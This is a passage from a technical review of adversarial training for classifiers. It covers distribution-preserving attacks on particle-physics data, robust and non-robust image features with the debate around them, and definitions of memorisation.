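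| Deaths in intensive care | 153 (33) | 65,093 | 36,791 → 9,198 | higher, by less |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 561 (548) | 82,902 | 8,239 → 1,647 | higher in some settings |
| Handwritten digits | 784 (560) | 111,514 | 56,000 → 11,200 | higher in some settings |

The paper plots the gains but doesn't give their values in the text, and it reports the number of repetitions as 100 in one place and 50 in another. The reduced sets came from a fixed random seed, apparently so that every repetition used the same examples. If so, the error bars reflect variation from the initial weights and the shuffling, but not from which examples stayed in the training set. One would want to see that last kind of variation to judge whether particular examples matter.

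The comparisons with other methods are more informative than the gains themselves. Two of the methods, CTGAN and TVAE, are generators that learn a table's distribution and produce new rows resembling the real ones. On the jet task, RDSA did about as well as CTGAN. Both kinds of additional data helped, even though a good generator reproduces the correlations in its training data and RDSA breaks them. This weakens the claim that broken correlations produce the gain.

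LowProFool's results fit poorly with the other half of the idea, that keeping each feature's distribution matters. LowProFool visibly distorts the single-feature histograms, yet on three of the four tasks where RDSA helped, it helped about as much or more. It did better than RDSA on the hospital data and about equally well on the digits and the activity data, where both attacks clearly beat CTGAN and TVAE. RDSA's results varied less from run to run, especially on the digits. On the jet task, LowProFool was the only method that failed to help.

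Flek and colleagues do not report results for shuffled inputs that failed to fool the network, for plain noise, or for an equal number of additional real examples. Adding real examples would have been easy, since more than 200,000 jets were left over from the reduction, and would have shown how much of the gain more data alone could produce.

### What the altered inputs teach a network

Training on RDSA examples can push a network away from the very correlation it needs. A constructed example, which does not come from any of these papers, makes this concrete. Two features each have a standard normal distribution in both classes, and the classes are equally large. The correlation between the features is $+0.8$ in class A and $-0.8$ in class B. Neither feature alone carries any information about the class, but the two together carry a lot. Two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$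 have the same sign with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

which is 79.5% for $\rho=0.8$. The rule "same sign means A, opposite signs mean B" is therefore right 79.5% of the time.

Suppose a network has learned this rule, and RDSA attacks it. A redrawn pair has opposite signs half the time, so the search needs two draws on average and almost never fails. Every altered A input that RDSA keeps has opposite signs, because only those inputs fool the rule. If these inputs keep the label A and make up half of A's training data, the share of that data with matching signs is

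$$\tfrac12\times 79.5\%+\tfrac12\times 0\%\approx 39.8\%$$

By the same reasoning, 60.2% of B's training data now has matching signs. A network that uses only the signs does best on this training set by reversing the real correlation and learning "same sign means B". That rule gets only 20.5% of real test inputs right.

A more flexible network could still learn part of the correlation. Real A inputs cluster along the line where the two features are equal, while altered B inputs spread more evenly over the region where the signs match. On that line, real A inputs outnumber real and altered B inputs combined once the features exceed about 0.8 in size, and a network could learn this as an exception. It would still learn less about the correlation than it could from the unaltered data.

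In this example, shuffling without the fooling test does much less damage. Half of the altered A inputs would then have matching signs, so signs would match in 64.8% of A's training data instead of 39.8%. The correlation would be weaker than in the real data but would keep its direction, whereas selecting the shuffles that fool the network reverses it. Without a comparison between filtered and unfiltered shuffles, the results on the six tasks cannot show whether the shuffling or the selection matters.

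The measurements that Flek and colleagues used to monitor the attack would also fail to detect it in this example. With both classes pooled, the correlation between the two features is zero before the attack, because $+0.8$ and $-0.8$ cancel, and it is still zero afterwards. The histograms don't change either. Apart from sampling noise, the Jensen–Shannon distance and $\langle c_c\rangle$ would therefore both be zero at a fooling ratio of 100%. A correlation matrix computed over all classes at once can miss pairwise relations that separate the classes, as well as relations like parity.

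Suppose each input also has a second pair of features, with the same correlations in each class as the first pair and independent of it within a class. Suppose too that the original network uses only the first pair, and that RDSA redraws only features from that pair. The altered A inputs have opposite signs in the first pair, but their second pair is unchanged and still has matching signs 79.5% of the time, so it is still good evidence for the label A. A retrained network that uses only signs does best if it classifies by the second pair and ignores the first.

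This is close to what Flek and colleagues hoped for, since the network has come to rely on a different correlation, but the attack left that correlation intact. Switching correlations alone leaves accuracy on real inputs at 79.5%. To improve it, the network would have to combine information from both pairs.

Redundancy among the features thus prevents the harm only if the unshuffled features still identify the class and the original network was making too little use of them. Shuffling every feature violates the first condition, because only the label of the original input remains. In a two-class task, that label is then the opposite of the original network's answer for a random combination of feature values.

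The six tasks fit this account reasonably well. Performance fell on the two tasks with 8 and 21 features and rose on the four with 87 to 784, where neighbouring pixels or successive sensor readings contain much of the same information. But the two tasks on which it fell also used by far the smallest networks and the smallest shares of the original training set, 0.5% and 1.5% compared with 20% to 25% for the others. Almost every method of adding data failed on those two tasks, so the cause may not be specific to shuffling.

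The deep cuts to the training set may have spoiled RDSA in another way. Flek and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can become volatile when data are scarce, because it depends on the histograms. Their pseudocode uses 1,000 bins per feature. With 1,000 Higgs events, that would leave an average of one event per bin, and each redrawn value would nearly match the value in a particular training event.

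### Unfiltered shuffles in the ECML-PKDD competition

A contest at ECML-PKDD 2025, a European machine-learning conference, provided something close to the missing comparison. The contest, "Colliding with Adversaries", was one of the conference's *Discovery Challenges* and covered attacks and defences for tabular physics data. One task was to build a classifier for top-quark and W-boson jets that was accurate on both clean jets and jets altered by RDSA. The score was the average of the two accuracies.

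The winning entry, which Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025) describe in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution*, used RDSA without the step that queries a model. For each of about 150,000 jets, they made 50 copies with 5 of the 87 features redrawn and another 50 with 10 redrawn, giving 15 million altered jets. Every copy kept the original jet's label, whether or not it would have fooled a model. They trained four networks for one pass each, two on half of the altered jets and two on all of them, and averaged the networks' outputs. Accuracy was 0.88 on clean jets and about 0.72 on altered jets. The entry's score of 0.80 was two points ahead of the runner-up.

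So a classifier trained on unfiltered shuffles can be fairly robust to RDSA, at least given many of them. It is unclear from the entry how much the shuffles contributed, because it also used a new architecture, random deletion of inputs, added noise and an average over several networks, without separate results for each. It also didn't include a version trained only on shuffles that fool a model. Stefanopoulos and Voskou dropped the query to produce data quickly rather than to test an explanation.

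The number of redrawn features fits the argument about redundancy. Changing 5 of 87 features leaves about 89% of feature pairs intact, and changing 10 leaves 78%. Most relations between features in an altered jet are therefore real, and a network can learn to identify the class from whichever ones remain.

Memorisation isn't ruled out either. In one pass through the data, a network normally trains on each example once, but here it trained on 50 or 100 mostly intact versions of every original jet. The winning classifier did at least do well on the competition's hidden test sets, which contained jets it had not been trained on. However, Stefanopoulos and Voskou report that improvements on the sample test sets carried over only partly to the hidden ones, and that accuracy on altered jets dropped significantly.

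The contest's other task was to fool a supplied jet classifier with the smallest possible changes. Stefanopoulos and Voskou won this task too, using gradient descent from many starting points, as they report in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025). Their attack fooled the classifier on all 5,000 jets, and the average change, summed over a jet's 87 features, fell to about 0.0012. Changes that small presumably leave the correlations across the dataset almost intact. Classifiers of this kind are therefore vulnerable to changes much subtler than RDSA's wholesale replacement of values, and being robust to one kind of attack need not make them robust to the other.

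### Attacks that try to leave correlations alone

If broken correlations are what makes RDSA examples useful, then examples that keep the correlations should help less. *Shapes are not enough* introduces an attack, CONSERVAttack, that comes close to providing this test. For each feature of an input, the program finds the direction of change that raises the classifier's loss and lists candidate changes in that direction. It then chooses the candidate that minimises

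$$\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{JS}}+\beta\,\Delta_F,\qquad \Delta_F=\frac{\|R^{\text{adv}}-R^{\text{clean}}\|_F}{\|R^{\text{clean}}\|_F}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance for the histograms, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two terms. The program can skip a feature if every candidate would disturb the statistics too much, and by default it stops altering an input once the classifier gets it wrong.

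The attack changed the classifier's answer for 89% of events on a Higgs boson dataset with 30 features, and for 67.5% on the jet data with 87 features. $\Delta_F$ averaged 0.182 on the jet data and stayed below 0.2 on the Higgs data. These values are not negligible, and they understate the proportional change in the correlations between different features. Every correlation matrix has ones on its diagonal that no attack can change, and these add to the denominator of $\Delta_F$ but never to the numerator.

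For the test with scarce data, the researchers cut the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000 and added up to one altered copy of each event. AUROC on clean test events rose in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average. The attack settings were looser than in the fooling experiment and let each single change disturb the correlation matrix five times as much. The gain makes it doubtful that an attack has to destroy pairwise correlations to be useful. The paper doesn't rule out that RDSA's destruction of them helps, because it compares the result only with a network trained on the reduced set, not with one trained on RDSA examples.

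Even if CONSERVAttack breaks higher-order relations, the correlation explanation still has the problem from the two-feature example, because an altered event that keeps its old label is evidence against the relation it breaks, whatever that relation's order. There is some evidence that the attack does break such relations. The researchers trained a second network, a detector, to distinguish altered events from clean ones. Discarding the events it flagged lowered the fooling ratio on the Higgs data to between 0.05 and 0.08. They infer that the detector uses structure beyond single-feature distributions and linear correlations, although it might also be picking up the changes that remain in those.

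A toy dataset in the same paper shows that a constraint on linear correlations can miss changes to nonlinear dependence. Events of one class form a round cloud at the centre of a plane, and events of the other form a ring around it. The two coordinates are linearly uncorrelated in both classes, but on the ring they are far from independent. CONSERVAttack moved many ring events into the centre and fooled the classifier on 35.4% of them. The single-feature histograms changed visibly here because the attack had only two features to alter, so it had to change each one a lot.

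The researchers also tried a stricter version that replaces the linear correlation with distance correlation, which is zero only if two variables are independent. This version succeeded on fewer events than the original attack on an equally small sample. It takes so much computation that they made only 2,500 altered events for training and 1,000 for testing. They used all of these in experiments with the detector, so it is not known whether such events improve a classifier. Because this version compares features in pairs, it would also miss a relation like parity.

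Training on CONSERVAttack examples also made the Higgs classifiers harder to fool. The researchers tested each classifier on events altered to fool other networks of the same design, trained from different initial weights. About 70% of these events fooled the baseline classifiers, and about 20% fooled the classifiers after repeated rounds of adversarial training. The test events came from the same attack as the training examples, so the improvement may not extend to other attacks.

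A third attack from the group changes the data even less. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, the attack can move each feature by at most three times its assumed measurement uncertainty. For a particle's momentum, this uncertainty is typically 2% of the measured value. Networks trained to tell altered events from originals did no better than guessing on any of the three tasks. The paper describes the attack as preserving correlations "to all practically accessible orders", but elsewhere states that it modifies higher-order ones. If it does, the change was too subtle for a network of the same design as the classifier to detect.

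The researchers trained three kinds of network on full training sets of clean and altered events together, and the effect on clean test events differed:

| Network and task | Simulated events or jets | Adjustable weights | AUROC, trained on clean events | AUROC, trained on clean and altered events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, top-quark or W-boson pairs | 100,000 | about 7,000 | 0.842 ± 0.001 | 0.840 ± 0.001 |
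| Graph network, quark or gluon jets | 50,000 | about 100,000 | 0.704 ± 0.002 | 0.716 ± 0.004 |
| Transformer, missing energy above or below a threshold | 150,000 | about 400,000 | 0.668 ± 0.003 | 0.660 ± 0.003 |

The graph network gained about as much as the Higgs classifier had gained from CONSERVAttack, with its full training data and with altered jets whose statistics seem almost identical to those of real ones. This is the best evidence in the group's work that adversarial training can improve clean performance without noticeably breaking correlations, but it comes from only one network out of three. The graph network had the fewest examples, which fits the idea that adversarial examples help most when data are scarce. But the transformer had fewer examples per weight than the graph network, and it got slightly worse.

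## Robust and non-robust features in image classifiers

The physics experiments compare test scores with and without adversarial training, but they don't show which patterns the trained networks use. Experiments on photographs come closer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that standard networks are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that do predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. If this is right, adversarial training makes a network robust largely by stopping it from using those patterns.

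### Useful and robustly useful features

In this literature, a feature is not one of the numbers in the input. It is any function $f$ that turns the whole input into a single number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. For two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, and with $f$ scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

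It is robustly useful if it still does so when an attacker picks the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes within the perturbation budget. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last layer before the final classification.

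Standard training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on features that the attacker can reverse.

### The constructed datasets

Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to build new training sets from CIFAR-10. They tested each classifier trained on these sets on the original test photographs.

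For the robustified dataset, they first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For each training photograph $x$, they took a different training photograph at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

where $g$ gives the robust network's last-layer features. The new image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. The features that the robust network uses should then be about as informative as before, while anything else in the image comes from the random starting photograph and has nothing to do with the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from the features of a standard network.

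| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control set, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified images, without adversarial examples, produced a partly robust network. The same happened with other architectures, so the images don't merely encode the original network's weights. But most of the robustness at a perturbation budget of 0.5 did not transfer. Each robustified image also copies the robust network's internal representation of one training photograph. If the robust network had memorised that photograph, the copy might contain some of the memorised information, so the result doesn't rule out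 memorisation.

The other two datasets look mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, chose a target class, altered the photograph within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 to make a standard network classify it as the target, and labelled it as the target. In the random-target set, the target is any class with equal probability. In the fixed-target set, it is always the next class on the list, so nearly every cat photograph has an invisible change and the label "deer".

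A new network trained on the random-target set gave the true label to 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs. One trained on the fixed-target set did so for 43.7%, although every image that looked like a cat in its training set had the wrong label. Random guessing would score 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. These are harder to interpret because "dog" covers 118 of the 203 original classes, and always answering "dog" would score about 58% on an unbalanced test set.

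### Why accuracy on fresh photographs matters

An older view held that adversarial examples exploit chance patterns in the training data. Suppose the training photographs of cats happen to be slightly brighter in the top-left corner. A network might learn this pattern, and an attacker could then make it classify a dog as a cat by brightening that corner of the dog's photograph. A second network, trained on such altered dog photographs labelled "cat", would learn that a bright corner means cat.

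That rule would be useless on new photographs, where the corner is unrelated to the class. The second network would score about 10% after training on the random-target set. It should do even worse after training on the fixed-target set, because it would learn to associate the visible content of those images with the wrong label. It actually scored 63.3% and 43.7%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in photographs neither network had seen. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, and got 55% and 44%.

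If networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples only because they overfit, reducing overfitting would be enough to make them robust. The experiments make that explanation unlikely, but they used attacks on standard networks, so they don't show whether an adversarially trained network memorises its examples or benefits from doing so.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies from its authors. Two of the comments affect how to interpret the accuracies.

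Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the random-target set may teach robust features. These features are initially uncorrelated with the randomly chosen targets, but the attack pushes every image slightly towards its target and may shift robust features in that direction too. Each shift is tiny, but a network can learn from them over 50,000 images. To measure this leakage, Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on only those features. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 23.5% after training on the random-target images and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target images.

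Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share of the total than Goh suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, because non-linear robust features could leak more. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-target set partly to deal with this problem. In that set, robust features indicate the wrong class. Any leak is too small to outweigh this, so relying on robust features lowers accuracy. Goh agrees that the fixed-target result is better supported, and it is the stronger evidence of the two despite its lower accuracy.

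Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that teach a new network almost nothing about the target class. The method attacks one network $f$ while keeping ten others, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, correct:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t-\alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f,x^t,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\nabla_x L(f_i,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The first gradient moves the image towards the target class for $f$, and the second keeps it in its true class for the other classifiers. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images and with ordinary PGD images. Under each attack, $f$ assigned the target class to more than 98% of images.

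| Attack | Also fools a newly trained network | Accuracy of the retrained network, true labels | Accuracy of the retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, $\ell_2$ | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With shifted labels, an answer counts as correct if it names the class after the true one, which is how the training images are labelled. Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned this association between visible content and label, and ignored the perturbations. This may be partly because the second gradient, besides avoiding features of the target class, adds evidence for the true class, which makes the association easier to learn. Still, these images fool $f$ without containing a pattern that other networks recognise, so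 some adversarial examples do exploit peculiarities of a single network.

Engstrom and colleagues accept this. They write that they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's "bugs" won't remove those examples. They add that a network should learn little from attacks that don't transfer between networks, since transfer happens when networks share features. In the original paper, the architectures that learned most from the fixed-target set were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs".

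Their reply is less convincing where they say that networks trained on the fixed-target set generalise better to the non-robust association than to the visible one. That was true in their own experiment, where the network scored 43.7% with true labels and 16.2% with shifted ones. It was only narrowly true in Nakkiran's $\ell_2$ run, which used a budget of 2.5 instead of 0.5, and false in the $\ell_\infty$ run.

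Nakkiran also constructed a case in which the data contain no fragile pattern and the network becomes vulnerable by memorising wrong labels. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the images, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image.

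Nakkiran also objects that the definitions of robust and non-robust features are vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real data and differs only at inputs that never occur. Goh separately showed that adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one produces a mixture that meets the definition of a "useful non-robust feature". Engstrom and colleagues grant that the definitions allow this. But an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the fixed-target set would learn the wrong classes, but their network did not.

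Eric Wallace suggested that training on the mislabelled images only distils the first network into the second, as training on any large set of the first network's answers might. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the labels on Nakkiran's images match the first network's answers just as well, yet training on those images doesn't reproduce its behaviour on real photographs. They accept that the second network copies *features* from the first, as they had claimed. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), an outside assessment, concludes that even the initially sceptical commenters could not refute the empirical argument and largely extended it. This conclusion is fair for the fixed-target result, but the random-target figure now needs Goh's caveat.

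### Small parts of visible patterns

It is unclear what non-robust features respond to. They could be artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would notice. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A tiny change to an image can imitate that texture, even though it can't imitate a whole dog.

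To test this, they trained networks on random-target and fixed-target images and then robustified the *test* photographs, so that only the features a robust network uses should remain informative. A network that relies only on unrelated artefacts should do no better than guessing on these photographs. On CIFAR-10, the random-target network scored between 21% and 24%, but leaked robust features could explain that. The fixed-target network, which controls for leakage, scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On the nine-class ImageNet set it scored 22% to 24%, with the same uncertainty about what guessing would score. The idea is plausible and would explain why robust and non-robust features are hard to separate, but the CIFAR-10 evidence is thin.

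In the same experiments, a standard network correctly classified 79.9% of the test images when Springer and colleagues had robustified them with a *slightly* robust network (budget 1/16), but 58.3% when they had used another standard network. So standard networks already respond to many of the features that a slightly robust network uses, and adversarial training need not create those features from scratch.

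### Two meanings of "correlation"

Ilyas and colleagues define "correlation" as the average of $y\,f(x)$, which relates one computed feature to the label. The correlation explanation instead concerns relations among the inputs. Two constructed examples show that a feature can be robust or fragile regardless of the order of the input statistics it depends on.

An image might have 10,000 pixels that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and whose mean is $+0.05$ in one class and $-0.05$ in the other. The average of all the pixels then has a mean of $\pm0.05$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign identifies the class almost perfectly. An attacker can reverse that sign by moving every pixel by 0.1, so the average is a useful but non-robust feature, and it depends only on the class means. The product of the three $\pm1$ inputs in the parity example, by contrast, is a robust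 feature that depends on a third-order relation. It still gives the right label when an attacker moves each input by up to 0.5, because moves of that size can't change any signs.

The constructed datasets therefore show how features correlate with labels, but not how many pixels each feature combines. A network that stops using non-robust features might use higher-order correlations more, less or to the same extent.

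Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) had earlier measured correlations between pixels in adversarial perturbations, in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, computed a perturbation $\xi$ for every test image, and averaged the products $\xi_i\xi_j$ for each pair of pixels. This covariance fell off with distance much faster than the covariance in the photographs. PGD and FGSM gave almost identical results.

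Roth and colleagues infer from the covariance of adversarial perturbations that a vulnerable network gives too much weight to short-range correlations and too little to long-range ones. If adversarial training corrected this, it would make the network use relations among distant pixels, much as the correlation explanation predicts. But the perturbations follow the network's gradients, so a purely linear classifier with irregular weights would also produce perturbations with short-range covariance, even though it cannot represent an interaction between pixels. The measurement also covers only pairs of pixels, and it comes from a standard network, so an adversarially trained one would be needed for comparison.

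### Adversarial training discards correlations that generalise

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' network by more than four points. When they built the fixed-target set by attacking the robust network instead of the standard one, a new network trained on that set scored only 5.8% with true labels and 65.5% with shifted ones. Perturbations of the same size now contained almost no useful pattern. This suggests that the robust network lost accuracy because it had largely stopped responding to fragile features, which still predict the class in new photographs.

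Ilyas and colleagues worked out the mechanism for two Gaussian classes with means $\pm\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The standard classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, and with a slight simplification of the problem, adversarial training learns the same mean but replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

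where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. The larger the budget, the more the identity matrix dominates.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. Their difference hardly varies within a class, so even a small gap between the class means along that direction is very informative, and the standard classifier gives it a large weight. But an attacker can reverse that gap with a small change to the pixels. With $1/\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives a classifier that treats the two pixels as if their correlation were about 0.87. In this model, adversarial training therefore makes the classifier rely less on the correlation between inputs. It moves from a rule that uses means and covariances towards one that uses means alone, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the correlation explanation. However,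 Gaussian data have no higher-order correlations, so we can't use this model to learn what happens to those.

A classifier can sometimes give up a predictive feature without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case in which many boundaries separate two classes perfectly. Standard training produces a fragile boundary, and only adversarial training produces the one that is both accurate and robust.

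### A theory with patches

The Gaussian model has a single linear classifier and can't say how a neural network comes to prefer one kind of feature during training. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove such a result for a two-layer convolutional network. Their images consist of $P$ patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. Every class $y$ has one robust feature $u_y$ and one non-robust feature $v_y$, which are fixed directions at right angles to each other and to those of all other classes. Each patch contains one of the two:

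$$x_p=\alpha_p u_y+\xi_p\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p=\beta_p v_y+\xi_p$$

where $\xi_p$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha_p,\beta_p$ are positive strengths. Two assumptions do most of the work:

- Robust features are much stronger in any one patch ($\alpha_p\gg\beta_{p'}$), like a cat's ear.
- Non-robust features fill many more patches, like faint fur texture, so that $\sum\alpha_p^\tau\ll\sum\beta_p^\tau$ for some constant $\tau\ge3$.

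The attacker's $\ell_\infty$ budget is about $\beta_p$, which is enough to replace a non-robust feature with another class's but far too small to hide a robust one.

Under these assumptions, standard training mainly learns the non-robust features. The network's activation function is cubic for small signals, so early in training a feature's growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over all patches. One patch of strength 5 contributes 125, while 1,000 patches of strength 1 contribute 1,000. The network therefore learns the faint texture, which makes it easy to fool. Li and Li prove that training on one-step adversarial examples suppresses the non-robust features and strengthens the robust ones. Their experiments on three image datasets agree with the theory.

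The proof explains a gain in robust accuracy without relying on either of the main explanations. Because the feature strengths are always positive, the classes already differ in their average patch, so the network can tell them apart without any higher-order correlation. The same features recur in every example of a class, so the network does not need to memorise individual examples. But Li and Li assume that each feature is either strong and rare or weak and common, and whether real images are like this is an empirical question. The theory also does not cover relations among several features, since the data contain none worth learning.

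### Revisions from 2026

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim about useful non-robust features from photographs to medical scans. However, *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) reports exceptions in networks that must recognise a single class and reject everything else.

Non-robust features can also cause errors on images nobody has attacked. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one ($\ell_2$ budget 1) on the 50,000 unaltered validation images of ImageNet. On 5,002 images only the standard network was right, and on 2,140 only the robust one was. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy by about six percentage points overall, but it helped on thousands of images.

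They attribute these 2,140 images to fine detail that misleads the standard network. After they removed high spatial frequencies, the standard network classified 31.8% of the images correctly. When they transplanted the fine detail onto images that both networks had classified correctly, the hybrid received the donor image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. They conclude that the detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the rest of its original image.

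If so, the standard network is relying on a joint pattern of coarse and fine structure, and the robust network does better by being less sensitive to it. That would count against the idea that robustness comes from using more relations among inputs. The evidence has weak points, however. The standard network got all 2,140 images wrong by definition, so any alteration could only raise its score on them. Both networks had recognised the host images, which may have been so easy to classify that they were hard to disrupt. It would also help to know how many of the 2,140 images a second standard network, trained from different initial weights, would have got right. The set of affected images is also unstable, since cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of them and added nearly as many new ones.

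Adversarial training also does not always keep the correlations that matter most. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it only for most training examples. For instance, most photographs of water birds have water in the background. In their model, they train a linear classifier on clean data, alter the data with an attack designed to fool it, and train a second classifier on the altered data. They then test the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

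With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and a moderately biased training set, the second classifier relied less on the spurious feature. With a heavily biased set, this happened only if the core feature separated the classes more cleanly than the spurious one. If the spurious feature separated them more cleanly, the second classifier relied on it even more. Experiments on synthetic data with ordinary adversarial training confirmed the pattern. A classifier can therefore still rely on a correlation after adversarial training because perturbations of the allowed size can't easily reverse it, even if the correlation fails when the background changes.

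## What memorisation is and whether adversarially trained networks do it

By the standard definition of memorisation, adversarially trained networks depend heavily on particular training examples, and more than networks from standard training do, although the image experiments do not show how far. However, researchers use "memorisation" to mean several different things.

### Four meanings of the word

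Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, collect seven definitions and complain that many papers use "memorisation" as a synonym for learning or fitting. Four notions matter here:

- A network stores an input if someone could recover the input itself, such as a training photograph, from the network.
- It memorises a label if it gets an example right only because that example was in the training set.
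- It fits random labels if it reaches high training accuracy on labels that an experimenter chose by chance.
- It leaks membership if its outputs help an observer to work out whether an example was in the training set.

The memorisation explanation is about the second notion. Merely fitting a training example is different, because a network that correctly classifies a clear training photograph of a car would probably have done so without training on that photograph.

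Random labels force a network to memorise, because the label of one example can't be predicted from the others, but it isn't clear that they make the network store the inputs. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, shuffled the labels on a set of face photographs and trained a ResNet-152 that fitted 99.6% of them. They then ran a model inversion attack, which tries to reconstruct the faces in a class from the network. The reconstructions were much less like the training faces than those from a network trained on the true labels (a distance of 1.249 compared with 0.768, on a measure of facial similarity). This doesn't prove that the weights contain no photographs, because the attack reconstructs what the faces in a class have in common, and after shuffling they have nothing in common.

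Reconstruction can also succeed when the network has stored little of its training images. Torp and colleagues deleted more than 97% of the pixels in each training image, and the attack still worked about as well. Across several privacy defences, the attack worked better on networks with higher robust accuracy. They attribute this to the features the networks use, since robust features look meaningful to people. Reconstructing a recognisable face from an adversarially trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network memorised anything.

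### Feldman's score

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman turned the second notion into a number. For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $D$ and an example $(x_i,y_i)$ in it, the score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{f\leftarrow A(D)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{f\leftarrow A(D\setminus i)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

where $D\setminus i$ is the training set without that example. The probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the initial weights.

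Suppose 100 networks train on a set containing an odd photograph of a bird, and 95 of them classify it correctly. Another 100 train without it, and 20 do. The photograph's memorisation score is $0.95-0.20=0.75$, so the networks' success on it depends mostly on having trained on it. For a clear photograph of a car, the two accuracies might be 1.00 and 0.99, giving a score of 0.01.

The same score for robust correctness replaces "right" with "right under every permitted change":

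$$\mathrm{mem}_\varepsilon(A,D,i)=\Pr_{f\leftarrow A(D)}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \ \forall\,\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]-\Pr_{f\leftarrow A(D\setminus i)}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \ \forall\,\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

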